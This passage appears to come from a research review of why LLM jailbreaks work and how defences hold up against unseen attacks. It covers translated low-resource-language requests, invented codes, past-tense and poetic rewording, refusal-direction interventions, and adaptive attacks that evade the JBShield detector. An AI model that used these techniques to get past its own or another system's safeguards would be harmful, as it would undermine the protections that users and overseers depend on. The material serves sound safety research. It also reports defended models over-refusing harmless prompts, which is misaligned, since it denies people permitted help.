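Mismatched generalization attributes these jailbreaks to abilities that reach further than safety training does. For a translated request, the idea can be written as

success rate = *u* × (1 − *r*)

where *u* is the share of requests that the model understands well enough to give a clear reply, and *r* is the share of those that it refuses. In Zulu, GPT-4 had *u* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.24, which gives 0.53. In Hmong it refused even less often, with *r* = 0.14, but it gave clear replies to only a third of the requests, so the attack did worse. The most dangerous language is therefore one that the model reads fairly well and seldom refuses in, which needn't be the one with the least text. (These values of *u* are rough, since some unclear replies may come from bad translations of the request.)

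The theory would be less plausible if a model gave detailed harmful answers in a language in which it couldn't do harmless tasks. It would also be less plausible if developers added refusals in a language to the safety training and the attack still worked as well as before. Deng and colleagues ran something close to the second test. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 50 examples in each of ten languages, 30% of them refusals of harmful requests. Unsafe answers fell from 10.2% to 4.0% for the plain translated requests and from 80.9% to 60.0% with the role-play prompt.

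That fits the theory, but the training covered every language in the test, so the result doesn't show whether Bengali examples reduce unsafe answers only in Bengali or make the model more cautious in every language. In a less controlled comparison in the same paper, SeaLLM-v2, a small model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 3–6% of requests in Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, but to 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili. However, its developers had also given it more pretraining in the Southeast Asian languages, so its ability and its safety training changed together.

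The theory is harder to use for forecasting, because outsiders can't see which languages the safety training covered. They use the amount of web text in each language instead, which is a better proxy for *u* than for *r*. A model should understand requests less well in a language with less text, which on its own would make attacks less likely to work. Scarce text therefore predicts successful attacks only to the extent that developers also neglect those languages in safety training.

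### Multilingual safety in newer models

The gap that MultiJail revealed has nearly closed for the largest developers' models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran the test on 13 models, most of them from 2025 or later. In the low-resource languages 24.5% of replies were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were all very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. The unsafe rate there was 2.8 percentage points higher for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 points higher for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 points higher for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The overall rates are much higher than those of 2023, perhaps because the models and grading differ, so the gap between languages is the more useful comparison. MultiJail's only low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese,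 so these results don't show how the models handle others, such as Hmong.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in four African languages. They used only 47 requests, chosen because machine translation handled them well. Single translated requests mostly failed. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10%, giving harmful replies to 17.4% of requests in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

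Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues found for Swahili on ChatGPT with the role-play prompt. Without that prompt, the rate was 7.94%, so ChatGPT never had much of a weakness in Swahili to repair. The low rates in Zulu are a better sign of progress, because GPT-4's rate in Zulu was 53% in 2023, although the requests were different.

Marx and Dunaiski also tested attacks spread over several turns of conversation. English was the most effective language, with an average success rate of 73%, compared with 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. The models gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in Zulu and Xhosa. When native speakers took over and adapted the conversation, the rate in Zulu rose by 13 points. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to better translation. But human attackers also raised the rate in English by 15 points, with no translation involved, so their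 ability to adapt could explain the whole gain in Zulu.

Changing the language can even make refusal more likely. Lee and colleagues sent short, direct harmful requests to 14 models in English and Korean. The five closed models complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while the five open-weight models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points. Mismatched generalization accounts for the open models' results but gives no reason to expect the closed models' extra caution in Korean. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) saw a similar split between two small models. Outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones. Safety training can apparently generalize too far as well as not far enough, and the theory doesn't predict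 which will happen.

### One refusal direction for many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models share a refusal mechanism across languages, which is evidence against the idea that safety training in English gave them no means of refusing in a language like Zulu. The researchers tested 14 languages on open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Yi families. They found a refusal direction using English prompts and removed it while the models processed 572 translated harmful requests. Compliance rose sharply in every language. Directions found using German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or higher.

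This is causal evidence that one direction controls refusal across many languages. But before finding each language's direction, the researchers discarded the harmful requests that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, so the directions describe refusal where it already works. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set, and the unaltered models complied with 57–83% of harmful requests in it. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2 9B cut compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

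A follow-up by Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The unaltered model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Deleting the English direction raised all four to about 98% or more. Because Bashkir and Tajik had little room to rise, Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each deletion used up:

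effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction on Bashkir requests, this is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81, a large effect even though the raw rate changes little.

Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse in these languages when something activates the direction, but a harmful request in Bashkir usually doesn't activate it. Adding the direction doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though. Arditi and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too.

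Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik prompts were much weaker. The Tajik direction still raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, so Ivanova's conclusion that these directions fail to control refusal reliably in any language is too strong for Tajik. The Bashkir direction did almost nothing in English, but a different layer might have given a stronger direction. The layer used was chosen to suit English, and the difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts looked more like the English one at later layers.

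### Does the model miss the harm, or notice it and answer anyway?

If the refusal mechanism is intact, the request must be failing to trigger it. Wang and colleagues blame poor separation, meaning that outside English the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together. They measured it with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to prompts of the same kind and *b* is the average distance to prompts of the other kind. A score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

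On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba, and between 0.21 and 0.25 in German, Thai and Chinese. By this measure the model separated harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues reply that the Yoruba clusters are compact, which raises the score even though they are poorly separated. That may be right, but it would mean the score doesn't reliably measure separation, which their explanation depends on. The scores fit that explanation better in Ivanova's experiment, where they were 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

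In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used probes instead. They paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording and length, translated both into 17 other languages, and sorted the languages into four tiers by how much text is available in each. On Llama-3.1-8B, translated requests succeeded about 8% of the time in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two. They then trained probes to tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones and scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

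Ifebi and colleagues found that the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in the top three tiers in all three models they studied. The third tier includes Hindi and Swahili, so the activations still carried information about harm in languages where the models often complied. That information faded in the bottom tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu the probes were close to chance in the late layers. The researchers infer that the models represent harm in third-tier languages, but too weakly to trigger refusal, and that they fail to maintain a representation of it in the lowest-resource languages.

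This is the best available answer to the question, but like other probe results it is correlational. Success was also defined loosely. Any coherent reply counted unless the grader called it a refusal, so the 100% reported for Yoruba on Llama probably includes worthless answers. A stronger test would be to strengthen the harmfulness direction on Hindi requests that the model answers and see whether it starts refusing only the harmful ones.

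If Ifebi and colleagues are right, mismatched generalization is harder to identify from a model's internals than it first seemed. A gap in safety training might leave the model unable to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, or it might leave the model able to recognise the harm but without that recognition leading to refusal. Internally, the second case would look much like competing objectives.

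The script a request is written in also affects success, along with the amount of text in the language. When Ifebi and colleagues rewrote translated requests in a different script, the success rate reached 98–99% for Korean on two of the models, although Korean was in the second tier. For Yoruba, in the bottom tier, the same change reduced it to zero on two models. In hindsight, the explanation may be that the models can still read Korean in Latin letters but can't read the altered Yoruba. To predict these results, an outsider would have had to test the models' reading ability first.

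### Codes taught inside the prompt

Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack depended on the model already knowing Base64, and a developer can add one well-known code to the safety training. By the time Yong and colleagues tried the attack on the June version of GPT-4, it succeeded on only 0.2% of requests. The attack in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) avoids both limits by teaching the model a new, random code within the prompt. It succeeded on 86.3% of requests from a standard test set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. This rate may not be comparable with one from single attempts, because an attacker can keep generating new codes.

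Safety training can't have included a code that didn't exist until the attacker generated it, so refusal has to generalise from other forms of text. The attack's chance of working depends on *u*, the model's ability to learn the code on the spot. A larger model may be just able to learn a code that only confuses a small one. Mismatched generalization therefore predicts, fairly sharply, that gains in ability should open up attacks that were impossible before. The paper varies the complexity of its codes and finds that vulnerability depends on complexity and model scale together, as this reasoning suggests.

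Researchers can also measure *u* in advance by checking whether a model can use a code on harmless text. They can then rule out codes that are bound to fail, but they can't tell which of the readable codes the model will refuse. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* presents evidence that the codes work by making it hard for a model's safeguards to classify the request. If decoding takes up most of the model's capacity, that would explain why a code of the right difficulty gets through, but a forecaster would still have to find that difficulty for each model by experiment.

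### The past tense

Putting a request in the past tense changes only a few words, and understanding the result takes no special ability. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this change gets past refusal, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024). They believe that the refusal examples used in training contained too few requests like this. To support this explanation, they showed that fine-tuning a model on past-tense examples teaches it to refuse them. The explanation has to pass controlled tests like this one, though a model would probably learn to refuse almost any recognisable form if researchers trained it to.

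The past-tense attack is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, in which inputs become riskier the less they resemble the safety data. Most models refuse a German translation of an English request even though it shares hardly any words with the original, while a past-tense version that keeps nearly all the words can get past refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the relevant distance is between the model's internal representations, which are similar for a request and its translation but distinct for a different tense.

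They offer this as a hypothesis, but if it is right, researchers could measure how far each rewording moves a request's activations and rank the rewordings by how likely they are to get past refusal before trying any of them. The hypothesis also fits Ivanova's finding that, in low-resource languages, harmful and harmless prompts differ along other directions than they do in English. A rival explanation is that the model treats a question about how people once did something as harmless because it sounds like history. In that case, safety training did extend to past-tense requests, but it wrongly taught the model that they are harmless.

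### Verse

Poetry is a much larger change of style, in a form that is common in pretraining data. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested harmful requests written as verse on 25 commercial and open-weight models. Handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and requests that a model had converted into verse about 43% of the time. Both rates were substantially higher than those for the non-poetic versions. The higher rate for handwritten poems suggests that something besides the verse itself matters, such as how indirectly the poem makes the request.

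*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) links the result to Wei and colleagues' theory, arguing that safeguards learn to detect harm in plain instructions and don't generalize to other styles. That's reasonable, but competing objectives would explain the result nearly as well, because a poem also invites the model to take part in creative writing. Neither theory explains why some developers' models complied with more than 90% of the handwritten poems when the average was 62%. Predicting that would require knowing how much figurative or literary text each developer had included in its safety training.

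For verse, *u* is close to 1 in any large model, so the half of the theory that outsiders can check rules nothing out. The same is true of legal drafting, sermons, regional dialect and most other styles that a model has read. The theory implies that some of these styles will weaken refusal but gives a tester no reason to start with poems.

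## Do explanations drawn from known attacks hold for attacks they have not seen?

When researchers explained why Zulu, codes and verse get past refusal, they already knew that these attacks worked. A harder test is to apply an explanation to held-out attacks, which were not used to build it. Two teams ran this kind of test on models' activations and reached opposite conclusions about whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism.

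### Undoing one jailbreak with another's vector

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether a change that undoes one kind of jailbreak also undoes others. They used 352 harmful requests and 26 kinds of jailbreak, including personas, forced openings and adversarial suffixes. For each kind that worked often enough on a given model, they computed a jailbreak vector

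*j* = mean of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

over 282 requests, at the last token of the instruction in one of the model's middle layers. Both prompts in a pair contain the same harmful request, so *j* mostly reflects what the jailbreak adds.

They then took up to 20 successful prompts of each kind, none of which they had used to build that kind's vector. Because these prompts had all worked before, the starting success rate was 100%. While the model processed the prompts and wrote its replies, they subtracted one vector from the activation of every token. They also tried a random vector of the same length to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

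Each range in the table below runs from the most effective jailbreak vector to the least effective. The figures are averages over several kinds of jailbreak, including the kind the vector came from.

| Model | Success after subtracting a jailbreak vector | Success after subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–1% | 61% |
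| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0% | 80% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0–5% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 9–18% | 57% |

A vector derived from adversarial suffixes stopped every jailbreak on the three models where the researchers tested it. The Llama results are less certain because they come from only two or three kinds of jailbreak and at most 50 prompts per model.

This is causal evidence that the vectors have something in common, but the jailbreaks might still work in different ways. Subtracting a vector may push the model towards refusing, and a strong enough push would stop any jailbreak, whatever it had changed. On three of the four models in the main analysis, the vectors pointed partly away from the harmfulness direction. Subtracting one therefore strengthened the harmfulness signal, which by itself can make a model refuse.

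To see how much of the vectors' effect came from harmfulness, they removed the harmfulness component from each vector and subtracted what was left. The average success rate after subtraction rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B and from 0% to 58% on Llama-2 13B, but only from 5% to 7% on MPT. Harmfulness therefore accounted for most of the vectors' effect on Vicuna and Llama-2, but hardly any of it on MPT. The method may not have removed everything related to harm.

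The vectors also damaged the models' other abilities. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna and MPT models, by up to 5 for the Llama models, and by 16 for Qwen, where the vectors had stopped almost every jailbreak.

### Predicting success on an unfamiliar attack

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tried to predict, before the model had written anything, whether a jailbreak would work. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which made 10,800 attempts (presumably counting the plain requests), and ran them on five small open models. An automated grader labelled each reply a success or a failure.

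The researchers then trained probes to predict that label from the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. Some probes were linear, meaning they computed a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and others were small neural networks. Half of the prompts had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

When the test prompts came from the same jailbreak methods as the training prompts, the probes were more than 80% accurate on Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate on Qwen-2.5 7B and Gemma 7B. The researchers also trained each probe on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested it on the tenth. Average accuracy on the held-out method was usually below 70%. Many probes did worse than guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%.

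Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. But the probes could instead have learned to identify the attack method and predict its usual result. If one method works 90% of the time and another works 10% of the time, such a probe will be right 90% of the time without detecting anything about why particular prompts succeed. Given a new method, it would have to base its prediction on whichever familiar method the prompt resembled, and it could easily do worse than chance. Success rates in the data did vary widely between methods. On Ministral, for example, the median was 26% and the best method exceeded 90%.

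Some of the held-out results may also be noisy. On Llama-3.2 3B, the best method worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 out of 300, so the probes had few successes to learn from.

Ministral was an exception, with consistently better probe accuracy on held-out methods. Kirch and colleagues describe it as having no explicit safety fine-tuning. Perhaps a jailbreak has less safety training to overcome in such a model, and the probe mainly needs to detect whether the model has understood the request.

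Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models. When they adjusted the activations until a probe predicted success or failure, the models' compliance with harmful requests generally changed in the same direction. The probes had therefore detected something that affects behaviour. However, this experiment used plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the same adjustment would stop an unfamiliar jailbreak. The researchers also acknowledge that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

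### Can both results be right?

The two findings are compatible, because stopping a jailbreak and predicting its success require different information. Suppose plain harmful requests have a refusal score of 10. Role-play prompts succeed when they lower the score below 6, but encoded requests succeed only below 2, because something else about them also affects the outcome. Adding 10 to the score would restore refusal in both cases. But a probe trained on role play would use 6 as its cutoff and wrongly predict success for every encoded request that scored between 2 and 6.

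Ball and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with plain requests, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A change that occurs in both successful and failed jailbreaks would appear in a jailbreak vector but wouldn't help a probe tell them apart. Chowdhury and colleagues found a change like this in role-play prompts. Even the failed ones lost most of the usual internal difference between harmful and harmless requests, although successful ones lost more.

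Ball and colleagues' results suggest that a shared mechanism doesn't necessarily predict whether a jailbreak will work. The jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness signal most weren't the ones that worked most often, and one persona prompt worked on about 96% of requests with Qwen while lowering the signal relatively little. Their vectors also worked least well on Llama-3.2 3B, the only model in both studies.

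A more direct comparison would test prediction and subtraction on the same prompts and models. Researchers could build a vector from nine attack methods and check whether its strength in the model's activations predicts which prompts from a tenth method succeed. They could then subtract the vector from the activations on those same prompts. If subtraction worked but prediction didn't, the difference would have to come from the tasks, not the choice of models or attacks.

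### Training models to refuse without the refusal direction

A defence can also test the explanation it is based on. If jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction, a model that can refuse without that direction should resist unfamiliar jailbreaks too. But an attack counts as held out only if researchers did not use it to form the explanation, train the model or choose between trained versions.

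In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) started from four attacks: a search for adversarial suffixes, a search that produces readable text, repeated rewording by another model, and handwritten templates. On Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, successful prompts from all four shifted activations away from the refusal direction. When they restored the direction to its usual strength for harmful requests, the attacks almost entirely stopped working.

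They then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests while deleting the refusal direction during part of the training. Because training changes the activations, they recalculated the direction every four steps. They also trained the models on ordinary conversations, with the direction left in place, to keep the models useful. The table shows average success rates over the four attacks, calculated from the published results.

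| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal training with the direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemma 7B | 35% | 26% | 9% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same harmful requests and refusals, so deleting the direction probably accounts for the additional improvement. The result of this controlled change supports the explanation but doesn't test it on held-out attacks. The researchers had drawn the explanation from all four attacks, even though the training didn't require running any of them.

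Other defences that don't use the refusal direction performed about as well on Llama-3 8B. Two methods that search for the most damaging disturbance to a model's internal numbers both had average attack success rates of about 9%. Yu and colleagues' method needed roughly a tenth of the computation because it deletes a known direction instead of searching for a disturbance. The explanation therefore reduced the computation the defence needed, but the low success rates alone don't show that the explanation is correct.

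With some of the suffixes that still worked, Llama-3 replied in Italian or very colloquial English. This suggests a limit, because Yu and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions. They recommend using more varied language in future.

### Deleting the direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal, which deletes a fixed refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. In their preferred setting, it selects each layer half of the time and each token within a selected layer half of the time, so any one activation loses the direction about a quarter of the time. They also gave the model the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply and trained it to refuse from there.

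The training therefore simulated two of the attacks that Xie and colleagues tested: deleting the refusal direction and writing the start of the model's reply. It didn't include adversarial suffixes, handwritten templates or CodeAttack, the programming attack that Chua and colleagues also studied. But Xie and colleagues compared several deletion rates on these attacks with Llama-3 8B, so the attacks may have influenced the design slightly.

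The programming attack is the most informative test because it differs most from plain harmful requests. DeepRefusal cut the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 0.2% on Llama-3 8B and from 89.6% to zero on Gemma 7B. The rate also fell from 49.0% to zero on Llama-2 7B, but ordinary refusal training had already reduced it to 0.4% there. On Mistral 7B, the rate only fell from 86.5% to 73.5%, although suffix and template attacks rarely worked any more.

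Mistral had much weaker refusals to begin with, answering 36.7% of harmful requests without any attack. Refusals learned mostly from plain requests during fine-tuning may not have extended to code. Another defence, which disrupts harmful internal representations instead of teaching refusal, reduced the programming attack's success on Mistral to 15.4%. Internal defences can therefore reduce the attack's success, even though training the model to refuse with one direction removed did little to stop it.

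Xie and colleagues also tested the two parts of their training separately on Llama-3 8B.

| Training | Programming attack | Adversarial suffixes | Attacker writes the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1% | 24.0% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% |
| Refusing after harmful openings | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| Refusing with the direction deleted | 5.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% |
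| Both | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Deleting the direction accounted for most of DeepRefusal's protection against the programming attack. This is a little surprising, because HARC, which strengthens the harmfulness and refusal signals, was least effective against this attack. DeepRefusal may have done better because it forces the model to refuse using the remaining information about harm.

Against adversarial suffixes, each part of the training did little alone, but the combination was very effective. Arditi and colleagues had found that a suffix weakened the refusal direction in a small Qwen model, which suggested that training with the direction deleted would help more than it did. But a suffix search also selects for suffixes that make the model begin its answer agreeably, so a model may need both to refuse without the direction and to recover from such an opening. The explanation based on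 the refusal direction is at best incomplete here.

Deletion also made Llama-3 refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. It refused 20.0% of them without deletion, 28.5% at the chosen setting and 49.5% when the researchers always deleted the direction. This test doesn't show whether the model would still complete harmless programming tasks in the same format as the attack. If it refused those too, the 0.2% would be partly due to the model refusing the format regardless of content.

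DeepRefusal also worked in languages its builders hadn't added to the training. On Llama-3 8B, the success rate of harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam fell from 20–29% to less than 1%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that one direction controls refusal in many languages. But Xie and colleagues compared these results only with the original models, so ordinary refusal training might have achieved some of the same improvement.

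### Giving a model several ways to refuse

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that ordinary safety training is "fail-open" because losing one direction is often enough to make the model comply. They wanted a model that would still refuse if part of its refusal mechanism failed.

Their method finds a refusal direction, trains the model to refuse without it, finds another direction in the retrained model, and repeats the process ten times. In each round, it deletes all of the directions found so far. If *q*₁ to *q*ₖ are those directions, adjusted to have length one and lie at right angles to each other, the method replaces each activation *x* with

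*x* − (*q*₁·*x*)*q*₁ − … − (*q*ₖ·*x*)*q*ₖ

The model then can't refuse by relying on a direction from an earlier round. On harmless prompts, the method deletes nothing and trains the model to keep its original behaviour.

The main test covered five models and six attacks: the four that Yu and colleagues had used, a persuasion attack, and one that changes the order of the words. After training, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 10.9% to 47.5% on the original models. With one of the defences that search for damaging internal disturbances, the average was 2.1%, and the difference from 1.6% could be due to chance. Coalson and Hong left Yu and colleagues' method out of the comparison because they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results.

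None of the six attacks was fully held out. Coalson and Hong had already measured how all six affect the refusal direction in ordinary models, and they used five of them, although with different requests, to choose the final version of each model. The success rate of the sixth, the suffix search, fell from between 17.5% and 59.5% on the original models to between 1% and 3%. The word-order attack still worked on 21.5% of requests with Gemma-2 9B, even though they had used it to choose the model.

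Later tests used attacks that were not used in the design. In one, where the attacker wrote the start of the model's reply, average success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The success rate was at most 5.5% on three of the models but between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3 8B. That model had resisted the six main attacks better than any other, and they succeeded on it only 0.5% of the time on average, so its resistance to them poorly predicted its resistance to this one.

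Another test used up to 7,200 random variations of each prompt, and the success rate fell from 98% to 14% on Llama-2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma-2 2B. A third test used two encodings and text without vowels. The success rate fell from 1.3% to 0.1%, but few of these attacks worked to begin with, probably because the models couldn't read many of the encoded requests.

Coalson and Hong also measured how the attacks affected the directions inside the trained Llama-3 8B. The first five directions were active on harmful requests. Adversarial suffixes weakened all five by 10% to 15%, while the rewording attack and the search for readable text weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong take this as evidence that some directions remain strong enough to make the model refuse.

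That account is plausible, since several of the directions can cause refusal when added to harmless prompts. But deleting all ten raised the rate of harmful answers only from zero to 1%, so the model must have some other way to refuse. Its resistance to jailbreaks may depend on that mechanism instead of on the directions that the attacks left partly intact. Coalson and Hong suspect that the mechanism doesn't correspond to a single direction.

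Deleting the earlier directions during training seems to matter. When the researchers deleted only the newest direction in each round, they could later make Llama-3 8B comply with 97% of harmful requests by deleting all ten directions. Attacks on a Gemma-2 2B model trained this way succeeded about five times as often as attacks on one trained with the full method.

### Detecting attacks without examples of them

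Researchers can also test an explanation by building a detector from ordinary prompts and trying it on jailbreaks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes one that uses 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones as references and requires no jailbreak examples. At every layer, the detector ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of a new prompt. It then records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank.

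The detector is based on the idea that a jailbreak prompt starts out close to harmful requests and moves towards harmless ones in later layers. For a harmless prompt, other harmless prompts should rank among the closest in every layer. In a made-up four-layer model, the nearest harmless prompt might rank 1, 2, 1 and 1 for an ordinary question but 60, 45, 8 and 1 for a jailbreak. The detector learns which sequences of ranks are normal for harmless prompts and flags the rest.

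Across ten kinds of attack and four open models, including Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, the pattern told jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an average AUC of 0.94. The lowest AUC for any combination of attack and model was 0.835. This is good evidence that a pattern found without jailbreak examples can apply to many kinds of attack. The evidence is only correlational, so it doesn't show that moving towards harmless prompts makes the model comply.

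The attacks were new to the detector, but some of the underlying requests may not have been. According to the paper, the reference and test prompts came from different datasets, but its description of the experiment lists one collection of harmful requests as a source for both.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Some of the attacks in these tests searched for prompts that worked on the defended model, but they didn't take account of how the defence worked. An attacker who knows the defence can look for a prompt that jailbreaks the model without producing the property the defence checks for. This tests whether that property is necessary for a jailbreak or only common among those that researchers have studied. A defence can do well against new kinds of attack and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

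The JBShield detector measures two internal concepts, one for harmful content and one for the presence of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt when both are strong. It detects many standard attacks, and its developers reported that suffixes designed to also evade it had a success rate of zero on Llama-3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used knowledge of the detector to design a stronger attack. Its success rate averaged 46.2% over five versions of the test and reached 53.4% in the version where it did best. The 53.4% covers only the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests tried.

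JBShield can also adjust the model's activations when it detects a jailbreak, and with this adjustment the highest attack success rate was 30.7%. Against the detector alone, attack success rates still ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% after it was recalibrated with different numbers of examples.

The new attack was still a suffix attack, a type that JBShield normally detects 98% of the time. The detector failed because the attacker knew what it measured, not because the type of attack was unfamiliar. The two concepts were therefore useful signs of ordinary jailbreaks, but a jailbreak could succeed without activating both.

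Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that measures the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt. It compares these 15 numbers with the usual patterns for plain harmful and harmless prompts, and flags a prompt that fits neither. They set its threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. It caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, but they had studied those prompts when designing it, so this wasn't a held-out test.

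They also tested the new detector on nine standard attacks, without using any jailbreaks to calibrate it. It caught every test prompt from five of them, including requests in Zulu and Base64. It caught only 58% from the rewording attack and 72% from the search for readable text, while JBShield caught 77% and 97%. However, JBShield had 30 examples from each kind of attack. The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 still need to be checked against harmless requests in those forms, since the detector might be flagging any unusual prompt.

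When Derya and Sunar attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked, the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. This is a large improvement, but JBShield's developers had also tested their detector against an attack aimed at it and found no weakness, so someone else may find a better attack on Derya and Sunar's detector. All of these experiments used a single model, Llama-3 8B.

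The detector based on nearby prompts did fairly well in a similar test on Llama-2 7B. Its developers tested it against three attacks designed to make a jailbreak's activations resemble those of harmless prompts. It caught 85% of the resulting prompts on average, and the estimated chance of both jailbreaking the model and avoiding detection was never more than 19%. For earlier detectors under attacks designed for them, the average was 74%. But the attacks could only target approximations of the new detector's score, so an attack using a closer approximation might work better.

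Derya and Sunar argue that their detector is hard to evade because jailbreaking the model requires weakening refusal, which moves the 15 measurements away from the pattern for harmless prompts. Their results fit this explanation, since the attacks usually overcame refusal but rarely escaped detection. But the explanation may apply only to jailbreaks that weaken the refusal direction. He et al. found successful jailbreaks that left a model's main refusal head fully active, and it isn't clear that such an attack would also move the measurements away from the harmless pattern.

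## Which kinds of jailbreak were foreseen, and by what reasoning?

The attacks in those tests were new to the defences, but researchers already knew they worked. Predicting a family of jailbreaks before anyone reports it is harder. Researchers have seldom tried this formally, so most of the evidence comes from conjectures and passing remarks in older papers.

A kind of jailbreak counts as foreseen here if someone predicted it before the first public report and named a class of inputs narrow enough that the prediction could have been wrong. "Attackers will find new jailbreaks" doesn't count, because it was almost certain to come true.

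The best candidates for predictions of new jailbreaks come from three papers published in 2023. In April, Wolf, Wies and colleagues used a mathematical model to argue that safety training has limits (*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*). In June, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether automated search could defeat safety training (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). In July, Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalization as explanations for jailbreaks.

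| Family | First public report | Earlier statement | Reasoning | How specific | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes against safety-trained models | July 2023 | Carlini and colleagues, June 2023 | Analogy with attacks on images, and evidence that existing searches were weak | Named text found by automated search, but no success rate or date | Yes |
| Low-resource languages | October 2023 | Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining | Named translation, but not which languages | Partly |
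| Random codes taught in the prompt | 2024 | Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | Larger models can follow codes that smaller ones can't | Named a different code and a future model | Partly |
| Hundreds of examples in one prompt | April 2024 | Wolf and colleagues, April 2023 | Mathematical model of how a prompt changes behaviour | Named long prompts, but not examples of compliance | Partly |
| Multi-turn attacks | April 2023 or earlier | None that qualifies | – | – | No |
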